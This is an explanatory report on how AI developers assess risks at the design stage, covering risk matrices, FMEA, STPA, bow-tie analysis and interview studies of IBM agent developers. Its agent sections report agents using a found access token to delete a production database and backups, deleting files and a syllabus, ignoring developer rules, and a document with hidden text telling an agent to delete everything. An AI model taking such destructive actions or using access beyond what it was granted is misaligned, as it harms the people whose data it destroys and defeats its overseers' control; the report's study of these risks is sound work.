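# How AI developers identify and assess risks at the design stage, and whether this leads to action

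## How risks are assessed before an AI system is built

Risk assessment means working out in advance what could go wrong with a product, how likely and how bad that would be, and what to do about it. Engineers have done this for aircraft and nuclear power plants for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) took it up more recently and do it less uniformly. Some companies employ ethics reviewers who follow a written procedure, while at others engineers raise concerns in meetings. Some laws now require assessments for certain systems, but most assessments are still voluntary.

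The design stage is the period before the decision to release a system, when a team is still choosing the system's purpose, data, model and safeguards. Assessing risks this early is useful because it is much easier to drop a planned feature than to withdraw one that people already use. However, the assessment relies entirely on predictions because nobody has used the system yet.

### Harm, risk and control

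A *harm* is a bad effect on someone or something. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, counts individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet among the things an AI system can harm. A *risk* is a possible harm combined with how likely and how severe it is. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the framework that NIST is now revising, similarly defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

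Working developers use the words more loosely. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose job is to manage the "social and ethical risks" of AI. Some took these risks to mean harm to users, some a breach of the company's published AI principles, and a smaller number a violation of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm and engineers from failure.

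A *control*, or mitigation, is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the broader definition in ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management: a control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and it may not always have the intended or assumed effect. Listing a control is therefore also a prediction that it will work, which somebody has to check later.

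### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company plans a tool that gives school pupils feedback on their essays. A pupil pastes in a draft, a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) comments on its argument, structure and grammar, and the pupil revises it. The company would follow the usual steps to assess the tool's risks before building it.

Developers begin by describing how the system will be used. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that the risks that matter depend on the use. They give the example of a model that occasionally writes a false summary, which hardly matters if someone wants the gist of a film review but matters a good deal if the document is a legal contract. For the essay tool, developers have to specify whether only the pupil sees the comments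 or the teacher does too, and whether anyone will turn them into marks. The same software could be used for practice or for grading, but a pupil could lose a place on a course only if it is used for grading.

Next the team lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects. Pupils and teachers are direct stakeholders because they use it. Indirect stakeholders are people affected without using it, such as parents, or a neighbour described in a pupil's personal essay who has never heard of the company now storing their story. NIST also notes that the communities a system may harm are not always its users.

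Then comes the list of harms. The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed usually started by reading about related technologies, imagining best and worst cases, and working through questions that their company had written for the purpose. Many wanted to bring in the people a system would affect, and did so when they had the time and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, has a longer menu. In it Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list seven ways of identifying risks:

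- bug bounties, which are payments to people who find and report flaws
- consultation with experts, users and affected communities
- fishbone diagrams, which trace an incident back to its possible causes
- forecasting
- risk taxonomies, which are ready-made catalogues of risks by category
- scenario planning
- threat modelling, a structured way of mapping how a threat could become real

Some of these methods don't suit the design stage. A bug bounty needs a working system to attack, and a fishbone diagram needs an incident to trace, though the incident can come from someone else's product. The rest can start from a written description of the system.

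The essay team would list dozens of risks. For example, the tool could mark correct spellings as wrong, or give pupils who learned English as a second language harsher comments than they deserve. A pupil could also describe abuse at home in an essay and receive comments on paragraphing, with no adult reading the essay.

The team now rates each risk for likelihood and severity, and chooses controls. It might add a setting for British or American spelling, test the tool's comments on essays by second-language writers before launch, and have the tool alert the school's child protection lead when an essay seems to describe abuse. The controls people propose depend partly on their training. Rismani and colleagues found that engineers tended to propose technical fixes such as filters or new training data, while ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the interface, to policy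 or to what users are told. Controls can also create new risks. A short story about a violent father will sometimes trigger the abuse alert, and the school may then ring a family that has done nothing wrong. The team therefore has to add the risk of false alerts to its list and rate it as well.

Last, someone decides whether and how to proceed. An *intervention* can be a change to the design, a delay, a limit on who may use the system, or a decision not to build it. NIST advises that where the risk is unacceptable, for instance where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the developer can manage it. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Where no law or industry rule sets the limit, the organisation does, so in this case the company that wants to sell the tool would judge how much risk is acceptable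 for the pupils who use it.

An *impact assessment* is a written record of a system's expected benefits, risks and controls. A team should expect to revise it. NIST sorts risk work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and recommends continuing them throughout a system's life.

### What happens when the ratings are multiplied

Teams commonly rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. For the essay tool this might give:

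| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks a correct spelling as wrong, and the pupil dismisses the comment | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Second-language pupils get harsher comments than their essays deserve | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| A pupil describes abuse at home and no adult reads the essay | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Based on these numbers, the team would deal with the harsh comments first, which seems sensible. But it would then give the spelling nuisance as much attention as the missed disclosure of abuse, even though the missed disclosure seems more serious.

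The scores only rank likelihood and severity in order. A likelihood of 5 might mean "every pupil, most weeks" and a likelihood of 1 might mean "one pupil in 100,000, once a year", so the frequencies would differ by a factor of millions while the scores differ by a factor of five. Severity is a bigger problem, because no one can say how many needless spelling comments are as bad as leaving one child in danger. Multiplying the scores still treats some number of those comments as equally bad, and nobody on the team chose that number.

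Risk matrices have the same weakness. A matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell is labelled low, medium or high risk. Some AI developers use simple ones in their published safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the standard critique, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can put very different risks in the same category, and different users may give the same risk opposite ratings. When common hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than guessing.

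A small calculation shows how that last result comes about. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, call anything above 0.5 high and anything else low, and suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard of severity 0.7 then has a frequency of 0.05. The matrix gives "medium" because one rating is high and the other low, although frequency times severity is only 0.035. A hazard of severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix gives "low" because both ratings are low, although the product is 0.14, four times as large.

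Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested the critique on Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 for twelve infections that can be passed on by blood transfusion. The more serious infections were indeed rarer. Risks rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. However, the matrix did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order, and they had to generate extra data points to produce a reversal. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them.

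Even with a better matrix, multiplying severity by frequency can rank a common, mild harm above a rare, severe one, as their figures show. HIV, with a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, scores 0.1. TT virus, which they placed in the lowest severity class, scores 3 because it is so common. This makes TT virus thirty times the risk that HIV is, a ranking few people would accept as a basis for running a blood bank. A team can easily avoid this problem by keeping the two ratings separate and discussing every risk of the highest severity, however unlikely. The precaution matters more for the systems that Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) have in mind, whose failures could be catastrophic for a whole society.

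### Two methods from safety engineering

Brainstorming tends to identify harms that people already have in mind. Safety engineers use more systematic methods, and researchers have tried to bring two of them into AI development.

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) dates from the 1940s, when engineers used it on military technology. The analysts break a system or process into parts and ask how each part can fail: it might not work at all, work only partly, do too much, or do something nobody intended. For each failure they write down the effect, the cause and the means of detecting it, and give three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, for how often the cause will occur, and for detection, where 10 means that the checks are least likely to catch the problem. The product of the three is the risk priority number. One line for the essay tool could read:

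*Function: mark grammar errors. Failure: marks a correct dialect phrase as an error. Effect: the pupil "corrects" good writing (severity 4). Cause: few dialect essays in the training data (occurrence 7). Check: teachers sample the comments once a month (detection 6). Priority: 4 × 7 × 6 = 168.*

Multiplying the scores has the flaw already described. If the team scored the missed disclosure of abuse at 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 9 for detection, it would get 90 and rank well below the dialect phrase.

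*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is younger. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, proposed in the early 2000s that accidents often arise from the way people, software and organisations interact, and not only from a part that breaks; she and John Thomas later built STPA on that idea. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, set out its vocabulary for AI. A loss occurs when something that a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. A controller is any person, organisation or algorithm that can direct something else, and what it does to direct it is a control action. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback comes back. Then they go through the control actions and ask when each could be unsafe: if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or too late, or keeps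 it up for too long or too short a time. For the essay tool:

*The tool (controller) does not send the teacher an alert (control action not taken) when an essay describes abuse at home (context), so a child in danger goes unnoticed (hazard).*

The final step is to ask how that could happen. Perhaps the developers assumed that teachers read every draft, while the teachers assumed that the software would warn them. Every component then works as designed, so an analyst who checks each part for failures may find nothing.

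Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried the method on three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin injector, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They had to adapt it in places, partly because an AI system's role can change. The sepsis software nominally advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the software in effect controls them. The feedback tool's role would change in the same way if a school made pupils accept every comment before handing in an essay. The researchers also added a cause of accidents that analysts of conventional machinery seldom have to consider: developers retrain or update a model, and its abilities outgrow the safeguards.

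### What happened when people tried them

In the fullest side-by-side trial, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a text-to-image tool, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They examined three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the finished tool. Each analysis of a stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Across the three stages, the researchers found more than 50 possible failures and hazards without detailed knowledge of the model.

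For the training data, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions, with some overlap. Both lists included a problem the authors had not seen discussed before: a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, or words used by particular social groups, so the tool would work poorly for artists from those groups. Only STPA identified problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. This is decent evidence that the methods help people think of risks, but weaker evidence about practice, since the analysts were researchers who reconstructed the development process from interviews, workshops and published documents. They also could not say how many of the 50 risks would ever happen.

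Practitioners have mostly commented on the methods rather than used them. In the 2022 interviews, Rismani and colleagues explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with participants for ten. Participants liked the structure, but they thought FMEA covered too little of how humans would interact with a system and STPA would need far more cooperation between teams. Several doubted that either would work for a general-purpose model with no fixed use. They were also concerned about scoring likelihood. One research scientist said of such concerns, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

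Five minutes is a weak basis for judging a method like STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that training takes a few weeks, even for someone who already works in system safety. The paper recommends that companies with no method of their own pick one threat, assign one or two people to it, and see what resources the analysis takes and what it finds.

Time may well be the harder obstacle. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* and interviewed eight. They attributed the low number partly to the subject, since admitting that one knew of a risk can create legal liability. The interviewees said formal hazard analysis happened mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. One had introduced a new method at a company, which valued the thinking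 but found the procedure too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said colleagues left a designer on the team out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but the complaints about time and incentives match what the larger set of interviews found.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a team with plenty of time would face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, other things have been built around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

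The essay company could easily decide this week that its tool will never suggest a mark, but it does not know whether suggested marks would do damage. In three years, with the tool in 400 schools, it might know that pupils write to please the software. By then the marks would be hard to remove, because teachers would have planned their lessons around them and the sales team would have promised them in contracts.

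Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments: a rule made too early may entrench a measure that does not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Early assessment is still useful despite both dilemmas. Developers can foresee some effects with a little effort and without years of data, such as some children writing about their home lives. For other effects, Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. A company can release a product to a few schools first, or keep a feature separate so that it can switch it off. AI developers also have more opportunities to correct a design than bridge builders do, because every retraining of a model reopens part of the design, but someone has to repeat the assessment each time.

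### Five steps from a risk to a smaller harm

An assessment may be thorough and still change nothing. To judge whether one did any good, it helps to ask about five things separately:

1. Did anyone notice the risk and state it explicitly, so that others could discuss it? This is called surfacing a risk.
2. Did the team rate it as worth acting on?
3. Did it reach someone with the authority to change, delay or stop the project?
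4. Did the design change, or did some other intervention follow?
5. Did the harm become rarer or less severe?

The trial of FMEA and STPA on the image tool concerns the first of these. The 2022 interviews by Rismani and colleagues address the third and fourth, with discouraging results. People who assessed a system were often outside the team that built it and could lack the power to act on what they found. Managers judged product teams by launches, so the teams had little reason to welcome a delay, and some fixes would have taken months or years. On the fifth, Bengio and colleagues report that evidence of real-world effectiveness remains limited, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are lacking.

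The essay tool could fail at any of the five points. The team might not consider that a child could disclose abuse in an essay. An intern might raise the risk, but the team may score it 5, the same as the spelling comments, and take no further action. If the team does take it seriously, its list of risks may go to a manager who has no say over the September launch. Even if the company builds the alert, a school might send it to an inbox that nobody opens during the holidays.

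## What developers of AI agents at IBM notice, rank and fix

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. For example, it can log in and cancel an order, whereas a chatbot can only explain how. An agent's mistakes take effect without a person acting on them, so its developers have to decide early what it may access and change.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM about the agents they were building. The most common uses were customer support, information technology and internal corporate services. The researchers organised the interviews around three barriers to acting on a risk: not knowing about the harm (awareness), not wanting to address it (motivation) and not being able to address it (ability). These categories come from the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which Sauvik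 Das, a co-author of the study, published with other colleagues in 2022 to explain why computer users adopt or ignore good security habits.

Awareness, motivation and ability correspond to the first, second and fourth of the five steps from a risk to reduced harm. The framework does not separately cover the third step, bringing a risk to someone with authority, but the developers brought it up. The interviews did not cover whether harm decreased.

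### How the interviews worked

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. It listed eight principles, such as accountability and fairness, and the developer picked the three most concerning for the product. Each principle came with a few specific risks, and the developer rated how relevant those were.

In the interview, which took about an hour, the developer first recalled recent team discussions of risks under each chosen principle. The developer then ranked five risks by importance and explained the order. The researchers had drawn these five at random from the risks the developer had rated relevant. Finally, the developer chose one risk that the team had already tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, consequences and controls.

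### What the developers noticed

Lee and colleagues counted how many developers raised each risk:

| Risk | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| The model's output is inaccurate | 19 |
| Nobody can explain or trace what the agent did | 16 |
| The agent leaks confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Connected tools and data are open to attack or damage | 10 |
| The agent breaks the rules its developers gave it | 8 |
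| The agent behaves differently when it repeats a task | 8 |
| Nobody knows who is responsible for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors build up across the system | 7 |
| Delays build up across the system | 4 |
| An attacker gains access to the agent | 3 |

These are counts of people who mentioned something in conversation. A developer who did not bring up leaks may still worry about them.

Ordinary chatbots pose most of these risks too, but autonomy makes them worse. Inaccuracy, for example, compounds over a multi-step task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). One developer of an IT agent had set a minimum accuracy of 80%, below which "the agent is actively harming your system".

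Broken rules are more specific to agents. Developers typically write rules, such as not sending certain data to outside tools, into the model's instructions. The model usually follows them, but nothing forces it to, and one developer said that such constraints were "not really constraints". Another developer's agent alarmed the company's cybersecurity team by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

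The developers mostly had to work out how to handle risks by themselves. Nine described agents as too new for their organisation to have established practices or experts, and one of them had found "zero resources available". Eight said hype made it hard to tell what agents could realistically do, and therefore which risks deserved attention.

### Why job losses and users' privacy got little attention

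Lee and colleagues cite a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries in which job availability and privacy were among the public's top concerns about AI. The developers at IBM did not treat either as central.

The gap on jobs began in the questionnaire, where only three developers chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, the principle that covers jobs. The study's appendix lists the three principles each developer chose. Performance and testing was the most common choice, with 24 developers, followed by transparency (20), reliability and safety (19), privacy and security (18) and accountability (17). Two developers chose fairness and two chose human-centred values.

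Developers could rank only the principles they had chosen, so 32 of the 35 had no chance to rank job losses. One developer, who worked on a customer-support agent, included the risk among their five and put it fourth. Nearly all the others left job losses out before the ranking began, rather than weighing them against other risks and finding them minor.

Lee and colleagues suggest that this came from the developers' focus, when looking for risks, on whether the product would work and whether people would use it, rather than from ignorance. Job losses come from many products together, so no single team has an obvious occasion to discuss them. Teams may also find it awkward to list a selling point as a harm, since a client may buy a customer-support agent precisely because it will need fewer staff. Staff whose jobs are at risk would probably have chosen a different set of three principles from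 the developers.

The evidence on privacy is less clear. Lee and colleagues report that developers considered product and business risks before end users' privacy. However, their appendix shows that of the 16 developers who had to rank at least one risk of the agent sharing confidential or personal information, 13 put such a risk first.

This is probably because the developers were thinking of leaks. They worried about company repositories, customer data and ID numbers reaching the wrong person or tool, and one ranked this first because "clients are always concerned" about it. They said much less about privacy in the wider sense of how much an agent learns about its users when nothing goes wrong. Many people would object to an agent reading their entire inbox to schedule one meeting, but a developer would have no failure to notice, because the agent leaked nothing and worked as designed.

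### How they ranked the risks

When developers explained their rankings, 14 referred to the quality of the agent's work, 13 to whether users would adopt the agent, 12 to how bad a failure would be after release, 11 to regulation and 9 to clients' concerns or current business goals. Lee and colleagues call this an implicit model of business success.

Such a model can protect people. The developer of an agent that handled credit card enquiries treated invented answers as a serious problem because they could cost users heavily. A bank also does badly if its customers receive false information, so it has both business and ethical reasons to prevent this. These reasons diverge for indirect stakeholders, such as support workers who lose their jobs, because they have no subscription to cancel in response. They can also diverge over time, as when one developer gave low priority to attacks that exploit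 misplaced trust because the issue was "much longer along the road map".

The developers also considered how ready they were to deal with each risk. Fourteen considered how much they trusted the model, the tools and the rest of the system. One ranked made-up tool commands last because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". Nine considered how hard a risk would be to fix. Unexpectedly, they ranked risks higher when nobody knew how to fix them and lower when the fix was easy. That is a sensible way to rank worries but a poor order for doing the work, since the team could finish the easy fixes quickly.

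### What held them back

The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 of the 35 mentioned. Developers have to build each control and then maintain it as attackers find new methods. Twelve said controls made the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with business priorities, nine that there was too little time, and six that the extra checks used too much computing power.

Fifteen developers described risks that they saw as somebody else's responsibility. Teams often assemble an agent from parts that other teams have built, so the person who notices a problem may have no control over its source. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security flaw, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the developer's team had to work around it. Another developer said "I'm the tech guy" and left anything beyond the technical work to the organisation.

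At some companies, a manager hears a concern and overrules it. In these interviews, the third step can also fail because each team assumes that another is responsible for the risk. The essay tool from the previous section would have this problem if one team built the language model, another built the teacher's dashboard and neither built the child protection alert.

### A bow-tie for an agent that can delete files

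The diagram the developers drew at the end of the interview is called a *bow-tie*. According to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026), it is widely used in oil and gas, aviation and chemical processing. The unwanted event goes in the middle. Its causes go on the left with *preventive controls*, which stop a cause from leading to the event. Its consequences go on the right with *protective controls*, which limit the damage after the event.

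Suppose a company is designing an agent to tidy its shared drive by deleting duplicates and old drafts. The event in the middle is "the agent deletes files that somebody needs". The left side might look like this:

| Cause | Preventive control |
|---|---|
| An employee types "clear out the old drafts", and the agent takes a signed contract for a draft | The agent lists the files and waits for approval |
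| The folder contains a link to another folder, and the agent follows it | The deletion tool refuses to act outside the folder that the employee named |
| The agent finds a stored password that gives it wider powers | Staff keep passwords where the agent cannot read them, and each password allows only a few actions |
| A document contains hidden text telling the agent to delete everything | The deletion tool accepts at most 20 files at a time |

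And the right side:

| Consequence | Protective control |
|---|---|
| Employees lose their work | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days |
| The company cannot serve its customers | A separate backup, which the agent's password cannot reach |
| Nobody knows which files are missing | A log of every deletion, which the agent cannot edit |

The folder link is a realistic cause. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case of it, since a junction is a type of folder link.

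A credential similar to the stored password was involved in an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a US startup that makes software for rental businesses. The startup's founder said that a coding agent had deleted the company's main database and its backups with a single command, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explained that the agent had found an access token (a password for software) on the user's machine and used it to give the command. Railway later recovered the data.

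Railway already had a suitable protective control, but only for deletions made through the dashboard, where it kept a customer's data for 48 hours. When a program sent the same request directly, as the agent did, Railway deleted the data immediately. Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that both kinds of deletion now have the 48-hour delay. A bow-tie at the design stage could have revealed this gap if somebody had thought to ask about both.

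An existing protective control can make an agent's mistake reversible. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports that an agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files later came back through Dropbox, a file-storage service.

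In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe the bow-tie as simple and quick compared with other techniques. The IBM developers completed theirs in less than an hour, far less time than FMEA or STPA took in the trial on the image tool. But Koessler and Schuett also warn that the method ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. At PocketOS, for example, a bow-tie would have shown the backups as a separate barrier on the right, but one command deleted them along with the database. Koessler and Schuett add that a bow-tie often only records what people already know, so it is better suited to checking controls than to discovering risks.

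### The controls, and what they cost

Many of the controls the IBM developers described reduce the agent's autonomy. Fifteen developers fixed some of the agent's actions or responses in advance, eight restricted its tools or how it could use them, seven made it ask a person to confirm, approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent to make the product more adaptable, "at a cost of repeatability", but by the time of the interview the agent followed a predefined workflow.

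Customers want an agent that can handle a vague request without supervision, but giving it that freedom creates the risks. Lee and colleagues consider this the central tension in building agents. One developer said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is."

Some controls conflict with the agent's autonomy more than others. Other developers made the agent's actions visible to users through traces, explanations or sources (13), filtered the data going in and out (11), or limited the agent's access to data and tools (9), in some cases to what its user was allowed to see. Fourteen used ordinary software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review. A log or a backup doesn't restrict the agent. Making deletions reversible can even justify more freedom, because the company can let the agent tidy the drive overnight without asking about each file. The conflict with autonomy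 is mostly on the left side of the bow-tie.

Two developers pointed out that some actions cannot be undone. A team can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend an email that the wrong client has already read. For irreversible actions, the team has to accept the risk, prevent the agent from taking the action, or make it ask for approval first. If the agent asks 200 times a day, the person approving the requests may stop reading them.

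### Do the controls work?

Ten of the developers struggled to assess the risks of their agents, often because they had no reliable set of right answers to compare the agent's work with. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Another could not get enough realistic examples from a client. A third doubted that any controlled test would reproduce the surprises of a live system.

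Thirteen developers said that mature controls did not exist yet. Six admitted that their controls reduced a risk without removing it, and one called his team's disclaimer about possible errors "a crappy solution".

The most common complaint, from 17 developers, was that the controls were themselves inconsistent. Fourteen developers checked the agent's work automatically, often with a second language model. One developer said, "You are introducing another point of failure."

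Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a second model checks every result and misses 20% of errors in general. If the misses are unrelated to what made the task hard for the agent, 2% of all results will be wrong and still pass the check. But the two models may have learned from similar data and find the same tasks difficult. If the checker misses 70% of this agent's errors, 7% of all results will be wrong and still pass, so the check will have achieved little. The team needs a few hundred tasks with known right answers to measure how many of the agent's errors the checker misses, and many of these developers lacked such tasks.

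Developers said they had changed their designs, but the interviews contain hardly any evidence that the changes reduced harm.

### How far this applies beyond IBM

All 35 developers worked for IBM, which is not a typical company. It had an internal AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks, although Lee and colleagues did not examine how well these covered agents. The researchers also recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of an agent, so the sample probably overstates how much developers in general notice. The obstacles they reported are more credible, because these developers were willing to act. The list of controls is also biased, because each developer chose a risk that the team had already tried to reduce.

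All the findings are based on what the developers said about themselves. The three researchers who coded the transcripts were IBM employees at the time. As a safeguard, they developed the themes in discussion with co-authors from outside the company.

Two earlier studies help to show which findings are peculiar to IBM. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers, almost all of them in Europe, between June and August 2024. The participants ranked five privacy risks by how urgent they were:

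- misuse, such as deepfakes
- poor management of data
- models that memorise and leak data
- unintended use of what people type into a system
- attacks that extract private information from a model

The 25 developers ranked the five items in 23 different orders. There are 120 possible orders, and 25 random rankings would produce about 23 different ones, so the developers as a group agreed no more than chance would predict.

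They gave reasons for their rankings, but the reasons conflicted. Some ranked a risk highly because it caused other risks, some because of a recent incident, and some put accidental harms above deliberate ones. A few ranked a risk lower because solutions already existed, as some of the IBM developers did. The researchers chose not to specify whether the risk was to users, developers or businesses, which must account for part of the spread in rankings.

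The two groups differed most over harms to society. Misuse ranked highest on average in the European study, and participants talked about propaganda, fake news and people impersonating a family member. Much of the difference is probably because Klymenko and colleagues asked about AI systems in general, while Lee and colleagues asked about the developer's own product. Developers seem able to think about harm to society but do not readily connect it with their own work. If so, asking them how each product might contribute to such harms will help more than explaining the harms.

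Both groups knew of more remedies than they could use with confidence. Klymenko and colleagues presented 19 ways of protecting privacy. General awareness was high, but few participants could point to concrete uses of the more advanced methods. The reasons they gave were cost, speed and loss of usefulness. Differential privacy, for instance, adds carefully measured noise to hide any one person's data. Some participants called it the gold standard but had trouble finding an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness. When asked what would help, 14 participants wanted clearer rules and standards, and 11 wanted better tools for detecting risks and testing remedies.

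For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who build software on models that others have trained, surveyed 86 more, and analysed 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. In the survey, 85% agreed that the available tests and benchmarks had gaps, 83% that they lacked staff, 74% that they lacked money and time, and 64% that safety came at the expense of performance. One interviewee said there was no metric for deciding whether a model was "safe enough".

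Only 12 of the 35 IBM developers, about a third, mentioned lost performance. This figure is not comparable with the survey figure, because it is easier to agree with a statement in a survey than to raise the same point unprompted.

Gao and colleagues also looked at when developers do their safety work. Of the 18 interviewees, 14 described testing a model for safety, but only five described studying information about the model beforehand. Three described looking into the data, and three working out what would be sensitive for the intended users. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to risks when they are still choosing a model. The evidence is thin, because the survey left out practices that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned. Still, it suggests that much of what developers call safety work happens after the main design choices.

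The incident database allows a comparison between what developers worry about and what goes wrong, which the other two studies do not offer. Unreliable models featured in 50% of the incidents and harmful or biased output in 32%, and the interviewees talked about both a good deal. Leaks of private data from a model worried eight of the 18 interviewees but accounted for only 2% of incidents. The database may undercount leaks, since the public rarely sees them.

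The clearest mismatch concerns people who rely on a system too much or use it for something it was not meant to do. This was a factor in 31% of incidents, but survey respondents gave it the lowest importance score of the eight concerns. All the scores were high, from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. However, one of the IBM developers took a similar view of his agent, calling it "just a tool for the office worker" and blaming the worker if it was not working well. Gao and colleagues describe an employer automating layoffs with no human oversight as one of the typical incidents.

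## Workplace AI incidents traced back to design choices

Interviews can show which risks developers notice and which controls they add, but not whether a design choice later hurts anyone. Researchers can study that by working backwards from cases in which something went wrong. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) did this for workplace AI systems in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They took their cases from the AI Incident Database, which Gao and colleagues also used, and asked whether each system had behaved differently from how workers wanted. If it had, they asked whether developers would have designed it that way.

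The researchers concluded that such a mismatch caused about 83% of the incidents and attributed about 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers. The evidence for these figures is weak, mostly because of how the researchers inferred causes from news reports. If the figures are right, companies could prevent most workplace incidents by asking workers what they want before building anything.

### What workers and developers wanted

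The preferences come from *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers in the United States about 171 computer-based tasks, such as analysing employment data. The workers rated tasks they knew well. Both groups rated how an AI system should behave when it helps with a task, using a scale from 1 to 5 for each of 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, fast or explainable, and strict or tolerant.

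Ranjit and colleagues report that workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers aimed for systems that were strict, imaginative and polite even at the cost of full honesty. A production engineer who asks about a fault wants a short checklist, and several courteous paragraphs of speculation get in the way. Teachers wanted more tolerance than developers did, such as software that could accept late coursework without a disproportionate penalty. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the individual and understand the task in depth.

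The published ranking of these gaps is based on ratings of 10,131 tasks by GPT-4o, which simulated workers and developers. The researchers first checked that its ratings resembled those of people. In the simulated ratings, the gap on straightforward versus polite was by far the largest, and practical versus imaginative came third. In the human ratings of the original 171 tasks, straightforward versus polite came second, behind whether a system should explain its decisions or make them quickly, but practical versus imaginative was among the smallest gaps. The finding about politeness is therefore fairly solid, unlike the one about imagination.

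### From 1,256 incidents to 179

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues collected every incident in the database up to November 2025 and used another language model, GPT-5, to sort them:

| What the researchers kept | Incidents | Task occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the database | 1,256 | |
| Incidents that happened at work | 286 | |
| Incidents involving at least one of the 171 surveyed tasks | 214 | 482 |
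| Incidents that a mismatch caused, in the model's judgement | 179 | 378 |
| Mismatches attributed to developers | | 293 |

A task occurrence is one task in one incident, so an incident in which a lawyer uses AI both to find precedents and to write a court filing counts as two task occurrences.

The 83% is 179 of the 214 workplace incidents that involved at least one surveyed task. The other 72 workplace incidents involved none of the surveyed tasks, so nobody knows how many of them had a mismatch. The 179 make up 63% of all 286 workplace incidents.

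The 74% is a share of task occurrences, not incidents, so it does not mean developers were responsible for three quarters of the incidents. It also doesn't match the paper's counts of 293 out of 378, which give 77.5%. The abstract's figure of 1,524 incident reports appears nowhere else in the paper. These discrepancies are small compared with the problems in the method, but anyone quoting the percentages should say what they are percentages of.

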